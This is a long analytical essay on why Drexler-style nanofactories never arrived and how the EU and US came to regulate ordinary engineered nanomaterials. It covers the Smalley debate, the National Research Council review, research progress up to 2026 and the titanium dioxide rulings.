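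Much of the press coverage reported the latest laboratory results. According to the National Research Council, Friedman and Egolf of Lehigh University found few newspaper articles on the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology in either the United States or Britain. The press therefore neglected safety, but these counts do not show that it covered gray goo instead. Newspapers may have favored enthusiastic stories about new discoveries.

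Two surveys of the scholarly literature seem to contradict each other. Bennett and Sarewitz found almost no interest in nanotechnology among social scientists and humanists in the 1990s. In 2005 they wrote that scientists' criticism of Drexler and Joy had kept self-replicating machines out of most mainstream discussion of nanotechnology's social effects. In 2009 Nordmann and Rip concluded that most nanoethics was too futuristic.

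Both surveys could be right. Bennett and Sarewitz were writing about self-replicating machines, while Nordmann and Rip's most prominent example was devices that read thoughts. A paper on brain implants counts as speculative but has nothing to do with nanofactories. The literature also grew greatly between the two surveys. Neither pair reported how many papers dealt with each subject, so the share devoted to molecular manufacturing is unknown. At most, the surveys show that academic ethics leaned towards speculation, much of it about human minds and bodies.

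A later review, *Innovative and Responsible Governance of Nanotechnology for Societal Development*, is consistent with this. Looking back in 2010 over the Initiative's first ten years, Roco, Harthorn and colleagues wrote that governance had concentrated on the first generation of products, which contain passive nanostructures, and that extreme predictions on both sides had receded. They were not neutral, since Mihail Roco had led the Initiative and was known to be hostile to Drexler's ideas, and Guston, a co-author, directed the Arizona centre. But the budget and the National Research Council's chapter both support their account of governance.

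The gap between the measures of money and attention is widest for the Act itself. All six subjects that Congress listed in section 5(c) were speculative, and at least two were about self-replicating machines. The list suggests that preparing for molecular manufacturing was a national concern in 2003, but the budget suggests that the federal government hardly prepared for it.

The budget is a better measure of what the country gave up than the text of the bill, because most of the speculative clauses led to little or no spending. But the budget leaves out the time that members of Congress, their staff, lobbyists and advocates spent on the bill. They spent part of that time arguing over whether to study the feasibility of molecular manufacturing. The dispute ended with an order to study self-assembly, which chemists already knew was feasible.

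## Could anyone have known that molecular manufacturing would not arrive?

Congress ordered a study of self-assembly, but scientists were already arguing in public about the question that advocates had wanted the study to address. They often conflated whether a nanofactory is possible at all, which nobody has settled, with whether anyone could build one by 2015 or 2020, as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology expected. By about 2005, the evidence was good enough to answer the second question with a fairly confident no.

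### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley set out his two best-known objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and he thought a machine would need a separate finger to control each of them. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off at the right moment.

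*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains Drexler's open letter in reply and three further letters between him and Smalley. Drexler called the many-fingered machine a straw man. In his designs, a tool holds a reactive molecule, and most of that molecule's atoms need no fingers because they stay bonded to their neighbours throughout.

A diagram printed with the letters shows how such a tool might release a carbon atom. The tool holds the atom by a double bond and pushes it into a strained bond on the workpiece, where it attaches. The tool then twists 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond, and pulls away, which breaks the other half. The carbon stays behind because, after the twist, it has two bonds to the workpiece and only one to the tool. This answers the sticky-fingers objection for this one reaction, at least in theory.

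The view Smalley attacked had some basis in Drexler's own writing. GiveWell quotes a passage from "Engines of Creation" in which Drexler wrote that assemblers would put atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement and so build almost anything the laws of nature allow. But Smalley's two objections do not apply to the machinery described in Drexler's technical book, which was already nine years old by 2001.

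Experiments also counted against them. In 1999 Lee and Ho, at Cornell University, used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule from a silver surface, carry it to an iron atom and bond the two. David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, cited this work in a Nottingham debate published as *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?* (2005). Lee and Ho worked at 13 degrees above absolute zero, and picked up and released the molecule with electric current. But Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who doubted much of Drexler's programme, said in 2011 that mechanical force had been shown to drive chemistry one atom at a time, and that Smalley had misunderstood this.

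Smalley next argued that any tool capable of precise chemistry would have to resemble an enzyme. Enzymes work only in water, he wrote, so they could never make silicon, steel or most of the other materials of modern technology. He was wrong about enzymes, since Aleksandr Klibanov of MIT had shown in the 1980s that some of them work in organic solvents containing almost no water. The argument also did not apply to Drexler's proposed factory, which contains no enzymes. The Foresight Institute later presented Smalley's remarks on its website as agreement that assemblers could do precise chemistry. Smalley had granted the point only to argue that such assemblers could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology".

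In his last letter Smalley finally raised an objection to the real proposal. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but mostly not the one the builder wants. Drexler had said that engineers could then choose different conditions or a different product. Smalley replied that the reactions that worked reliably might make up "a very, very short list". Drexler's calculations suggested that well-chosen reactions could run a million or more times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Only experiments could show who was right, and hardly anyone had done them.

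According to a 2004 article in The New Atlantis, nobody had made a scientific case against Drexler's ideas that held up in the dozen years since he had explained them rigorously. That was roughly true, but it didn't help anyone estimate when to expect a molecular factory.

### Heat, dirt and diamond

Richard Jones criticised Drexler's published design. At the Nottingham debate he agreed that sophisticated nanoscale machines must be possible, because living cells are full of them. However, cells use floppy parts in water, whereas Drexler wanted stiff parts that work like ordinary machinery, so the success of cells does not show that his machines would work.

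In ordinary machinery, force equals mass times acceleration, but for a tiny part in water, mass hardly matters. Friction absorbs most of the force, and water molecules constantly knock the part about at random (Brownian motion). Cells use these collisions. According to Jones, a muscle protein changes shape because water molecules collide with it, and ATP synthase, the rotary enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, is more than 95 per cent efficient.

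Drexler knew about thermal motion and proposed to overcome it with stiff materials. The basic calculation supports him. If an arm behaves like a spring of stiffness *s* at absolute temperature *T*, its tip strays by about √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*s*), where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. With an arm 100 times softer, the tip strays by 0.2 nanometres and would often hit the wrong atom. Thermal motion does not rule out the factory, but engineers need stiff, precise parts before they have a machine that makes them.

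J. Storrs Hall, chief scientist of the software company Nanorex, replied to Jones that bacteria have propellers, electric motors and driveshafts, although evolution has not produced such parts at larger scales. Hall also showed simulated gears that could be over 90 per cent efficient. Peter Feibelman then asked from the audience how anyone could trust such simulations, since their formulas for the forces between atoms are typically terrible. Hall said that this was largely true, that he was working on better formulas, and that he would not trust his life to them without experiments.

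Jones was more worried about contamination. The simulations generally assumed perfect surfaces with no atoms free to react, but a stray molecule caught between two moving parts could break bonds and set off uncontrolled reactions. Forrest answered that a system able to build atom by atom could also keep out contaminants, but admitted that nobody yet had such a system. He added that hydrogen would seep through diamond-like material and that cosmic rays would occasionally disable a conveyor belt. Spare parts could make up for the cosmic-ray damage, but contamination is a harder problem because the first factory would have to be built with tools that cannot keep it clean.

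Jones could imagine the machinery working in an extreme vacuum at 3 degrees above absolute zero, but he wrote in a 2008 article that devices confined to such conditions would have almost no economic importance. The energy needed for cooling supports his conclusion, even though a factory could in principle stay cold and sealed while making products for use outside. Pumping heat from 3 degrees above absolute zero up to room temperature takes at least 99 times as much energy as the heat removed. If making each kilogram of product released about 100 megajoules of waste heat, the figure Freitas took from Drexler, cooling alone would take about 2,750 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

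Moriarty's main objection was about materials. He thought Drexler had chosen the chemistry in "Nanosystems" carefully and cleverly, but saw no reason why the same methods should work for nearly every element. GiveWell was unsure whether Drexler disagreed, since Drexler discussed only a limited range of materials. The objection defeats the popular promise of a machine that makes virtually anything, but it leaves open the possibility of a factory that builds only in diamond, which could still make many weapons.

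Jones also came closest to forecasting what happened. The Center had written that a fabricator within a decade was plausible. In 2004 he replied that this would be highly implausible even if scientists understood all the science and only the engineering remained, and that they were very far from understanding it. He also pointed out that the advocates disagreed about the route, since Drexler favoured starting with soft, protein-like materials while Freitas and Merkle wanted to build directly in diamond. Hall, who was on the advocates' side, told the Nottingham audience that there was "quite a long hard road ahead". An official who knew no chemistry could have noticed that the advocates had not yet made their first tool and disagreed about how to begin.

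### Three reviews

The National Research Council committee published its feasibility chapter in 2006, after a workshop of experts in February 2005. Congress had asked about self-assembly, and the committee also considered molecular manufacturing.

Simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, so the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts. If one join in a million fails, about 37 per cent of devices with a million joins will be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 with ten million joins. The committee concluded that very complex products would need additional measures, such as sorting out bad components or restricting how the parts can move.

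The committee found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, which it said used accepted scientific knowledge. But it found it hard to judge whether his machines were feasible, because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that nobody could reliably identify the best research path. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory experimentally. Its suggestions included defining a few basic experimental steps and doing proof-of-principle studies that would be useful in their own right.

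It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to current studies of space elevators. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

The chapter was a fair account of the science, but it gave policymakers little guidance, because an outcome nobody can predict might have a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance. The committee could have said more about dates. It calculated that if the smallest features in chip factories kept halving every five years, industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, or around 2046. Building a factory out of molecular machinery is much harder than patterning a surface, so the committee could safely have added that a nanofactory by 2020 was very unlikely.

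Drexler later told GiveWell that leaders of the nanotechnology community in Washington had tried to prevent the study and then pressed for a negative answer. He also said that someone had removed the recommendation for experiments from the executive summary, and that the recommendation received little attention. But advocates noticed it immediately. A Foresight Institute blog post, *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, quotes a short version of the findings that includes the call for experiments. The writer thought the review was quite good by Washington's standards, and guessed that Peter Diamandis, who sat on both the committee and Foresight's board, had played a big part in it. If so, the committee was under pressure from both sides.

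Drexler meanwhile helped lead the technical roadmap whose launch had prompted Treder to set up his task force. *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), from Foresight Nanotech Institute and Battelle, grew out of four workshops, three of them at US national laboratories, and Jones was among the participants. The first of its three horizons covers what already existed, such as ribosomes, folded DNA and microscope tips. In the second, artificial machines build things in liquid. Factories that work without a solvent come only in the third. The overview gives no dates for these horizons, and the introduction warns of "immense technical challenges" and a path that is "apt to be a long one".

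The summary contains one checkable forecast, which is that continuing Moore's law (the regular shrinking of computer circuits) would demand atomic precision, probably within 15 years. That deadline passed in 2022, when manufacturers began making what they called 3-nanometre chips. The closest wires on these chips were still more than 20 nanometres apart, centre to centre.

John Randall of Zyvex Labs, a company working on atomically precise manufacturing, described the immediate obstacle in Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Proceedings of the Roadmap Working Group*. Microscopes had been able to position things precisely enough for more than 17 years, but researchers lacked a tool tip, with every atom in a known place, that could pick up a molecule the right way round and reliably transfer it. They had designed a tool to place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond, and calculations suggested that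 it would work, but nobody had made it or worked out how to reload it after each use. A few months later, Treder still thought nanofactories were plausible by 2015 to 2020.

Randall preferred a method that did not need such a tool. In this method, a microscope tip removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-coated silicon surface, and fresh silicon then sticks only to the bare spots. Repeating the process builds a solid one layer at a time. This was a practical idea for making small silicon structures, but it was far from a desktop factory.

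By 2014, when GiveWell interviewed five people for its review, even the optimists' dates depended on large conditions. Drexler and Phoenix thought a serious programme might succeed within a decade of starting. Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, a scientist at MIT who advised GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project, expected it to take longer. Marblestone thought the dangers were extremely unlikely to arise in the next ten years, and he was right. Moriarty's optimistic guess was that in about 30 years microscopes might be able to build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom. The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because Drexler also said that nobody would develop the technology for a long time unless attitudes and research priorities changed.

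Marblestone suggested monitoring the field and periodically deciding whether to pay for research, policy work or more monitoring. Drexler thought that close observers would see the technology coming, because structures would become stiffer and machines would have more moving parts years before anyone had a factory. He also thought that major policy research would be premature until more people accepted that the technology was feasible.

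This weakens the Center's case considerably. Factories might multiply in weeks once built, but if developing the first one takes years and leaves visible signs, governments can watch for those signs cheaply and prepare later. Phoenix answered that a secret programme might give no warning. Marblestone replied that observers would notice gaps in chemical shipments, funding and researchers' time, and both he and Drexler considered such a programme unlikely at the time. GiveWell's caution is hard to attribute to hostility, since the review's author, Nick Beckstead, had worked with Drexler at Oxford and relied heavily on his views.

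### Hard science, little money or fear?

Knowing that nanofactories were not coming soon is easier than explaining why. Jones thinks progress was slow mainly because the science is hard. Drexler blames misconceptions, hostility and the lack of a coordinated programme. Phoenix adds that research leaders opposed the field because they feared for their budgets.

In his interview with GiveWell, Phoenix estimated that the world spent about $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing. Jones thought that about £10 million a year for ten years, or some $150 million in all, would lead to progress. On these figures, the field was getting about a fifteenth of what it needed just to make progress, so the Center's dates depended on a programme that no one was funding. But this leaves open why funders stayed away. The work might have looked hopeless or frightening, or unlikely to pay off soon enough.

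Fear affected what scientists said. Jones wrote that alarm about gray goo and similar scenarios gave mainstream researchers "a strong stimulus" to declare the whole vision impossible. Smalley's last letter supports this. After arguing about the chemistry, he described a talk to about 700 school pupils near Houston. Nearly half of the 30 best essays they had written for the talk assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Baum reported that Smalley also believed talk of such dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology.

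However, the dates do not fit Phoenix's account very well. He said that scientists working on molecular manufacturing began to face career problems in the mid-1990s, partly because of doubts about feasibility and partly because leaders of organisations such as the National Nanotechnology Initiative and the NanoBusiness Alliance worried that policymakers would cut nanotechnology funding. But the Initiative and the alarm over Joy's essay both began in 2000, and the alliance followed in 2001. These leaders' fear of cuts cannot have caused career problems that began five years earlier, although ordinary scepticism about feasibility could have.

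Better evidence comes from work that was funded. In 1989 Don Eigler of IBM spelled out the company's name in 35 xenon atoms. According to Jones, this attracted investment, but the hoped-for advances did not follow, and funding fell. In 2008 Moriarty won a British public grant worth about $3 million over five years to test Freitas and Merkle's proposals for mechanosynthesis in diamond. That year Zyvex and its partners also received nearly $10 million from the US military research agency DARPA and the state of Texas to develop atomically precise manufacturing. None of this led to anything close to a nanofactory. Moriarty made his 30-year guess after his five-year grant had ended.

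His grant counts against both of the other explanations. It funded the chemistry that a nanofactory needs, at a time when fear of gray goo was supposedly keeping such work out of public laboratories. Several years of work did not produce rapid progress. But the grant was small, and nobody knows what a billion dollars would have achieved.

Drexler's softer route is a larger test. Protein design and DNA nanotechnology were well funded for medicine and basic science, and both advanced enormously, but nobody has used the results to build the stiff machinery of the 1992 design. Jones told Open Philanthropy (2014) that he was more optimistic about these soft approaches than about scaled-down mechanical engineering. He thought it completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. Few people have worked on that transition,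 so lack of effort may partly explain why it hasn't happened.

On balance, difficulty explains most of the delay. Lack of money was partly a result of the difficulty and partly a separate cause. Fear added somewhat to the delay by encouraging scientists to dismiss the subject without examining it. Jones's *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (Soft Machines) describes opponents who thought the flaws too obvious to need serious argument, and supporters who replied to every criticism that *Nanosystems* had already dealt with it. Neither habit encouraged experiments.

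If fear was more important than this, the warnings helped to prevent what they warned of, and the absence of nanofactories would not show that they were baseless. Joy could have called that a success, since he wanted the research to stop. Drexler could not, because the warnings would also have suppressed the great benefits he expected from molecular manufacturing, and he had told Smalley that failing to develop it would amount to unilateral disarmament. But fear probably had little effect on the dates, even if it cost the field the whole £10 million a year from 2000 onwards. Jones expected that sort of money to bring progress in making molecular machines, not a factory by 2020.

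### What exists in 2026

Parts of the 1992 proposal have arrived.

| What a nanofactory has to do | Has anyone done it by 2026? |
|---|---|
| Position a tool to about 0.1 nanometres | Yes, since about 1990 |
| Make a chosen bond by moving molecules together | Yes, for a few reactions |
| Make a million such bonds a second with one device | No |
| Build stiff machinery with every atom in its designed place | No |
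| Copy the whole production system | Only with ready-made DNA parts, in liquid |
| Assemble a kilogram in under three hours | No |

Mechanosynthesis researchers have recently made progress on the problem that Randall described in 2007. Users of an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope rarely know which atoms are at the end of the tip. In the "inverted mode" that Cowie and colleagues used for their short carbon chains, the tools are instead specially made molecules standing on a flat surface, which also produce an image of the tip. The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies introduced the method in a 2025 paper with dozens of authors, including Freitas and Merkle. A sizeable team is therefore now paid to work on the problem, and its progress will be a better test of whether money was the main obstacle.

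Removing hydrogen from silicon has proved useful in quantum computing. The National Research Council committee noted in 2006 that Australian scientists had used the technique to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. In 2025 an Australian team reported an 11-qubit processor made this way. Placing atoms slowly is worthwhile when a device needs only a few and each is valuable, but not when making a kilogram of ordinary goods.

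In 2023 a New York University team described a robot made of DNA, about 100 nanometres across, that picks up DNA parts, lines them up so that ultraviolet light can weld them together, and releases the result. It can also make copies of itself. The late Nadrian Seeman, who founded DNA nanotechnology and sat on the roadmap's steering committee, was a co-author. But the robot works only in liquid, and people have to make its parts, raise and lower the temperature, and switch the light on and off. It could not survive in the wild or build a centrifuge.

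AI has had its greatest effect on proteins, the starting point of Drexler's 1981 plan. DeepMind's AlphaFold made it possible to predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington then developed RFdiffusion, a program that generates new protein structures to specification. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with AlphaFold's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper. In 2022 Baker's group had reported designed proteins that fit together as axles and rotors, although only random thermal motion turned them. In 2025 the group used AI to design enzymes that carry out a multistep reaction.

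In mechanosynthesis, AI has so far mainly saved time at the microscope. Researchers at the University of Alberta trained a program in 2018 to recognise and repair blunt microscope tips, and in 2020 a German team used machine learning to lift single molecules off a silver surface. Designed proteins are much closer to what Drexler described in 1981 than anything available in 2005, but they are soft molecules that work mostly in water, and nobody has yet used them to build a stiff machine.

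## What remained: the regulation of engineered nanomaterials

Nanofactories were never built, but companies went on making ordinary nanomaterials in bulk. *Nanomaterials*, a review by ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and workplace safety, reports that companies make in France or import more than 400,000 tonnes a year. These materials go into products such as paints, textiles, food and sunscreens. Neither the European Union nor the United States wrote a separate safety law for nanomaterials. The European Commission chose an "incremental approach" and adapted existing laws, according to *European nanomaterial legislation in the past 20 years*. The United States relied on its 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act.

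### Half the particles

A law that treats nanomaterials differently has to define them, which is difficult because most powders contain particles of many sizes. In 2011 the European Commission recommended classifying a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension.

A powder with 60 particles that are 50 nanometres across for every 40 that are a micrometre across is a nanomaterial because 60 per cent of its particles are small enough, although those particles make up only about 0.02 per cent of its weight. A powder with 49 particles of 90 nanometres for every 51 of 110 nanometres is not a nanomaterial, even though the nanoscale particles make up about 34 per cent of its weight.

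The Commission preferred counting particles to weighing them because a few large particles can outweigh a great many small ones. According to the European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022), one particle a millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion particles of 100 nanometres. But counting is much harder than weighing, because particles stick together and a laboratory has to pick out the individual ones within each clump. In 2025 the Commission's laboratories were still producing standard samples to help others measure particles correctly, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Two certified reference materials* (2025).

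The 50 per cent threshold has no scientific basis. The European Commission's scientific advisers had suggested 0.15 per cent, but the Commission decided that this would cover too many common materials. The 2011 text allowed lawmakers to lower the threshold to as little as 1 per cent where they had particular concerns. No EU law did lower it, and the Commission removed the option in 2022 despite strong objections from campaign groups.

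The 2022 revision also limited the definition to solid particles, which excludes droplets and bubbles, and replaced a list of special carbon materials with a general rule for very thin rods and plates. Under the revision, a powder with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre of material is not a nanomaterial, so companies do not have to count its particles. A powder of identical spheres one micrometre across is exactly at this threshold, because a sphere's surface area divided by its volume is 6/*d*, where *d* is the diameter.

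The European Commission deliberately excluded solid objects with internal nanoscale structure from its definition of a nanomaterial. A nanofactory would therefore fall outside the definition, and so would most of the products that advocates expected it to build. The broader American definition of nanotechnology guides research funding but has no regulatory force.

Not all EU laws use the recommended definition. REACH, the main chemicals law, adopted the 2011 version, as did the laws on biocides and medical devices. The cosmetics law covers materials that are intentionally made at this scale and are insoluble or persist in the body, and it sets no minimum percentage of particles in the size range. A powder with 40 per cent of its particles in that range may therefore count as a nanomaterial under the cosmetics law but not under REACH. The Commission tried to bring food law into line, but the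 European Parliament refused, according to the OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), a collection of reports from governments and other bodies. In mid-2025 the Commission was considering the same change for cosmetics, and it planned to propose a revision of REACH that December.

### What companies have to do in Europe

| EU law | Main duties for nanomaterials |
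|---|---|
| REACH (chemicals) | Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must describe its nanoscale forms and supply safety data on them |
| Cosmetics | Companies must generally notify the Commission six months before sale and print "nano" after the ingredient's name; colours, preservatives and sunscreen filters need approval instead |
| Biocides | Approval of an active substance does not extend to its nanoscale form unless the approval explicitly includes it; the label must name any nanomaterial |
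| Food | Engineered nanomaterials need approval before sale, and the list of ingredients must identify them as "nano" |
| Medical devices | Checks are stricter the more likely the particles are to get inside the body |

REACH matters most because it applies to a substance whatever product it ends up in. The Commission added nano-specific requirements in 2018, effective 1 January 2020. Before then, a company could register titanium dioxide without saying how fine it was. Now it has to report the size distribution, shape, surface area and surface coating of each nanoform (the law's term for a nanoscale version of a substance) and show that its safety tests are relevant to that nanoform.

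One substance may come in dozens of nanoforms that differ slightly in size or coating, and testing every one would be expensive and kill many animals. REACH therefore lets companies register a "set of similar nanoforms" and use the same data for all of them, if they can justify the grouping. Regulators and industry agree that this part of the law works badly, because nobody is sure how similar the nanoforms must be. The European Chemicals Agency, which runs REACH, funded a two-year project to find workable criteria. The researchers reviewed more than 1,000 papers and drafted a decision tree. Blue Frog Scientific's *Advancing Regulatory Approaches for Nanomaterial Sameness & Grouping* reports that they have published their final report.

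Approval for food is so demanding that the first nanomaterial to pass as a novel food, an iron compound for dietary supplements, did so only in 2022. The European Food Safety Authority also asks for data on the small particles in additives that fall below the 50 per cent threshold, so manufacturers cannot avoid scrutiny by staying just under it. The "nano" labels indicate the size of the particles but not whether they are dangerous, since the Commission says that its definition implies nothing about hazard.

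### One nanotube at a time in the United States

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical. Carbon nanotubes count as new. A nanoscale version of an existing chemical, such as titanium dioxide, generally does not, because the agency classifies chemicals by their molecular identity, regardless of particle size. Between January 2005 and mid-2025 the agency received almost 300 notices for new nanoscale chemicals.

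The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely has enough safety data to judge engineered nanomaterials, so it usually lets a company proceed under an order that limits exposure. It can then issue a "significant new use rule", which extends similar limits to everyone else. A company that wants to exceed those limits must notify the agency at least 90 days ahead and wait for its decision.

Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *EPA Issues Final SNUR for Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes (P-22-163)*, describe a July 2026 rule for a single type of nanotube. Companies may use it only as an additive in making batteries, and must process it with equipment that stops at least 94 per cent of it from escaping. Until measurements show how much is in the air, workers at most sites must wear respirators that reduce the amount they inhale by a factor of 1,000. The warning label must mention cancer and genetic damage.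 The rule also restricts releases to water.

This system has one advantage over the European one, in that the agency can impose precautions while the toxicology is still missing. Its disadvantages are secrecy and slowness. The July rule refers to a confidential site, a confidential concentration and other confidential products, and according to the OECD report, the agency sometimes cannot even reveal that a chemical it has restricted is nanoscale. In December 2023 the agency issued separate rules for four nanotubes, as Bergeson and Hutton (2023) report in *EPA Issues Final SNURs for Four Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes*, and in mid-2025 it was reviewing four more.

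EPA issued a separate rule for nanoscale versions of existing chemicals in January 2017, "after over a decade of effort" according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Promulgates Final TSCA Reporting and Recordkeeping Rule for Nanoscale Materials* (2017). According to EPA's *Fact Sheet*, companies must report once on each material, however little they make. They must state what it is, how much they make, how they use it, how people might be exposed to it, and what they know about its safety. A joint letter, *Request for Continued Stay of Nanoscale Materials Reporting Rule* (2017), asked EPA to delay the rule until six months after the agency had issued guidance, but the rule took effect four days after the letter.

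By May 2025 the agency had received 90 reports, only one of them in the previous twelve months. The low number does not prove that companies are ignoring the rule, because a one-time reporting duty should produce fewer reports over time and the rule exempts materials that have no novel properties. But 90 reports in almost eight years cannot cover the whole American market.

### Registers, tests and standards

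France has collected far more reports. Since 2013, anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year there has had to declare it in a register called R-Nano. The REACH threshold is one tonne a year, so the French register includes many small uses that European registration misses. Belgium, Denmark, Sweden and Norway also set up compulsory registers.

Between 2013 and 2017 R-Nano received 52,000 reports. ANSES found that 90 per cent of the data describing the materials, such as their size and surface area, were unusable. Only 10 per cent of the reports correctly listed what the material was for. The agency blamed exemptions the government had granted to make reporting easier at first, and also complained that confidentiality rules restricted the use of the good data.

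Some of the difficulty is technical. Nanoparticles can clump or sink in the test liquid, so the cells at the bottom of a dish may receive much more or much less than the intended dose. The OECD has a working party that adapts standard safety tests to such problems. Its work matters because OECD members accept each other's data from approved tests, so companies don't have to repeat them in every country. In January 2026, the Nanotechnology Industries Association (2026) announced an updated OECD guide to preparing and dosing samples, some 20 years after the working party began.

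The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a committee that works on vocabulary, measurement and reference materials for nanotechnology. ISO defines the nanoscale as "approximately" 1 to 100 nanometres, which is precise enough for a voluntary standard, but a regulator has to decide how to treat a particle of 101 nanometres. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists health and safety practices among its subjects.

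### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide shows how these rules work on a familiar substance. Manufacturers have used it as a white pigment for about a century, and it whitens paint, pills, sweets and toys. When the particles are fine enough, it becomes transparent but still absorbs ultraviolet light, which makes it useful in sunscreen.

The case for treating titanium dioxide as a possible carcinogen rested on experiments with rats. In the most important one, which the German toxicologist Uwe Heinrich and colleagues published in 1995, rats that breathed very fine particles of it for two years developed more lung tumours than rats that breathed clean air. But rats can get tumours from almost any insoluble dust if they inhale more than their lungs can clear. If the dose in this experiment was that high, the tumours may be poor evidence about titanium dioxide in particular or about people who inhale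 much less of it.

*The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how the EU classified titanium dioxide. In 2016 ANSES proposed classifying it as a substance presumed to cause cancer when inhaled. The next year a committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommended a weaker category, "suspected". In 2019 the Commission applied this category to powders in which particles no more than 10 micrometres across make up at least 1 per cent of the material.

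Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued, and in November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification. The main dispute was over the density the committee had used to estimate how much space the dust took up in the rats' lungs, and so whether it had overloaded them. The committee used the density of the individual particles, but the particles clump, and the clumps contain empty space. If half of each clump is empty, the same weight of dust fills twice the volume, and the lungs were more overloaded than the committee thought.

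France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 the court's Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion before they rule, recommended overturning the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide*. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. The judges said the General Court had overstepped by deciding which density was appropriate, a scientific question, but they agreed that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors.

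In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the campaign group foodwatch feared that the judgment would encourage industry to challenge other classifications, and called it contradictory. That charge is too strong, because a court can find that experts overlooked something without saying what the right answer was. The legal scholar Bailleux makes the subtler criticism that the judges relied on conceptual distinctions to avoid properly reviewing the scientific assessment. The judges also did not decide whether a substance that harms rats mainly by filling up their lungs has the "intrinsic" property of causing cancer that the law requires for classification. After nine years, the EU had neither a classification nor a ruling on that question.

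France announced in 2019 that it would ban titanium dioxide as a food additive, known as E171, from the following year. Van Kasteren's article for a Belgian sceptics' group, *Doorgeschoten voorzorgsprincipe?*, called this precaution gone too far and pointed out that the European Food Safety Authority saw no scientific reason for a ban. In May 2021 the authority changed its position. After applying its new guidance on nanoparticles, it could no longer rule out damage to DNA and so could not set a safe dose, though it had not found that E171 harms people. The EU banned the additive in food in 2022 but still allowed it in medicines. Canada's health department in 2022 and an expert committee of two United Nations agencies in 2023 reviewed much of the same evidence and saw no need for a ban.

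Neither measure depended on the definition of a nanomaterial. The European Food Safety Authority found that at most half of the particles in E171 are smaller than 100 nanometres, and much of the additive therefore probably falls below the definition's threshold. The size limit in the cancer classification was 100 times larger than the upper limit of the nanoscale. Research on nanoparticles influenced the food ban through the new guidance, but the power to impose it came from ordinary food law.

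The rules that do depend on the definition have been less strict. Sunscreens may contain up to 25 per cent nanoscale titanium dioxide, unless they are sprays that people could inhale. Under REACH, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has been checking whether companies supplied the required data, and the checks were still going on in 2025. ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check* (2023) concerns one set of titanium dioxide nanoforms, whose name the agency redacted. National laboratories in Italy and Croatia have been working on ways to detect E171 in food, since the ban is hard to enforce without a reliable test.

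### Are the rules working?

REACH's new requirements for nanoforms got off to a poor start. CosmeticOBS's *Companies need to provide more data on nanoforms* reports that when they took effect in 2020, the chemicals agency had received submissions for 36 substances, compared with the roughly 300 it had expected. The agency warned that nanomaterials without a valid registration were on the market illegally. According to Chemycal, a regulatory news service, half of the dossiers failed a basic completeness check.

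The agency had based its estimate partly on the French and Belgian registers. Pigment manufacturers replied that 30 per cent of the pigments, dyes and fillers on the EU's list of nanomaterials should not have been there. Even if the whole estimate is cut by 30 per cent, companies had registered only 36 of the remaining 210 substances, or 17 per cent.

Regulation had improved by 2025, but not enough for the German authorities. The German Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025) calls the requirements a good first step but concludes that many dossiers still lack the required data and that some of the necessary tests do not exist or do not suit nanoforms. Companies often leave old dossiers unchanged because they have no effective obligation to update them, and the chemicals agency has reviewed only a few. Under a loophole in REACH, a company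 that buys a coarse material and turns it into a nanoform does not have to register the nanoform.

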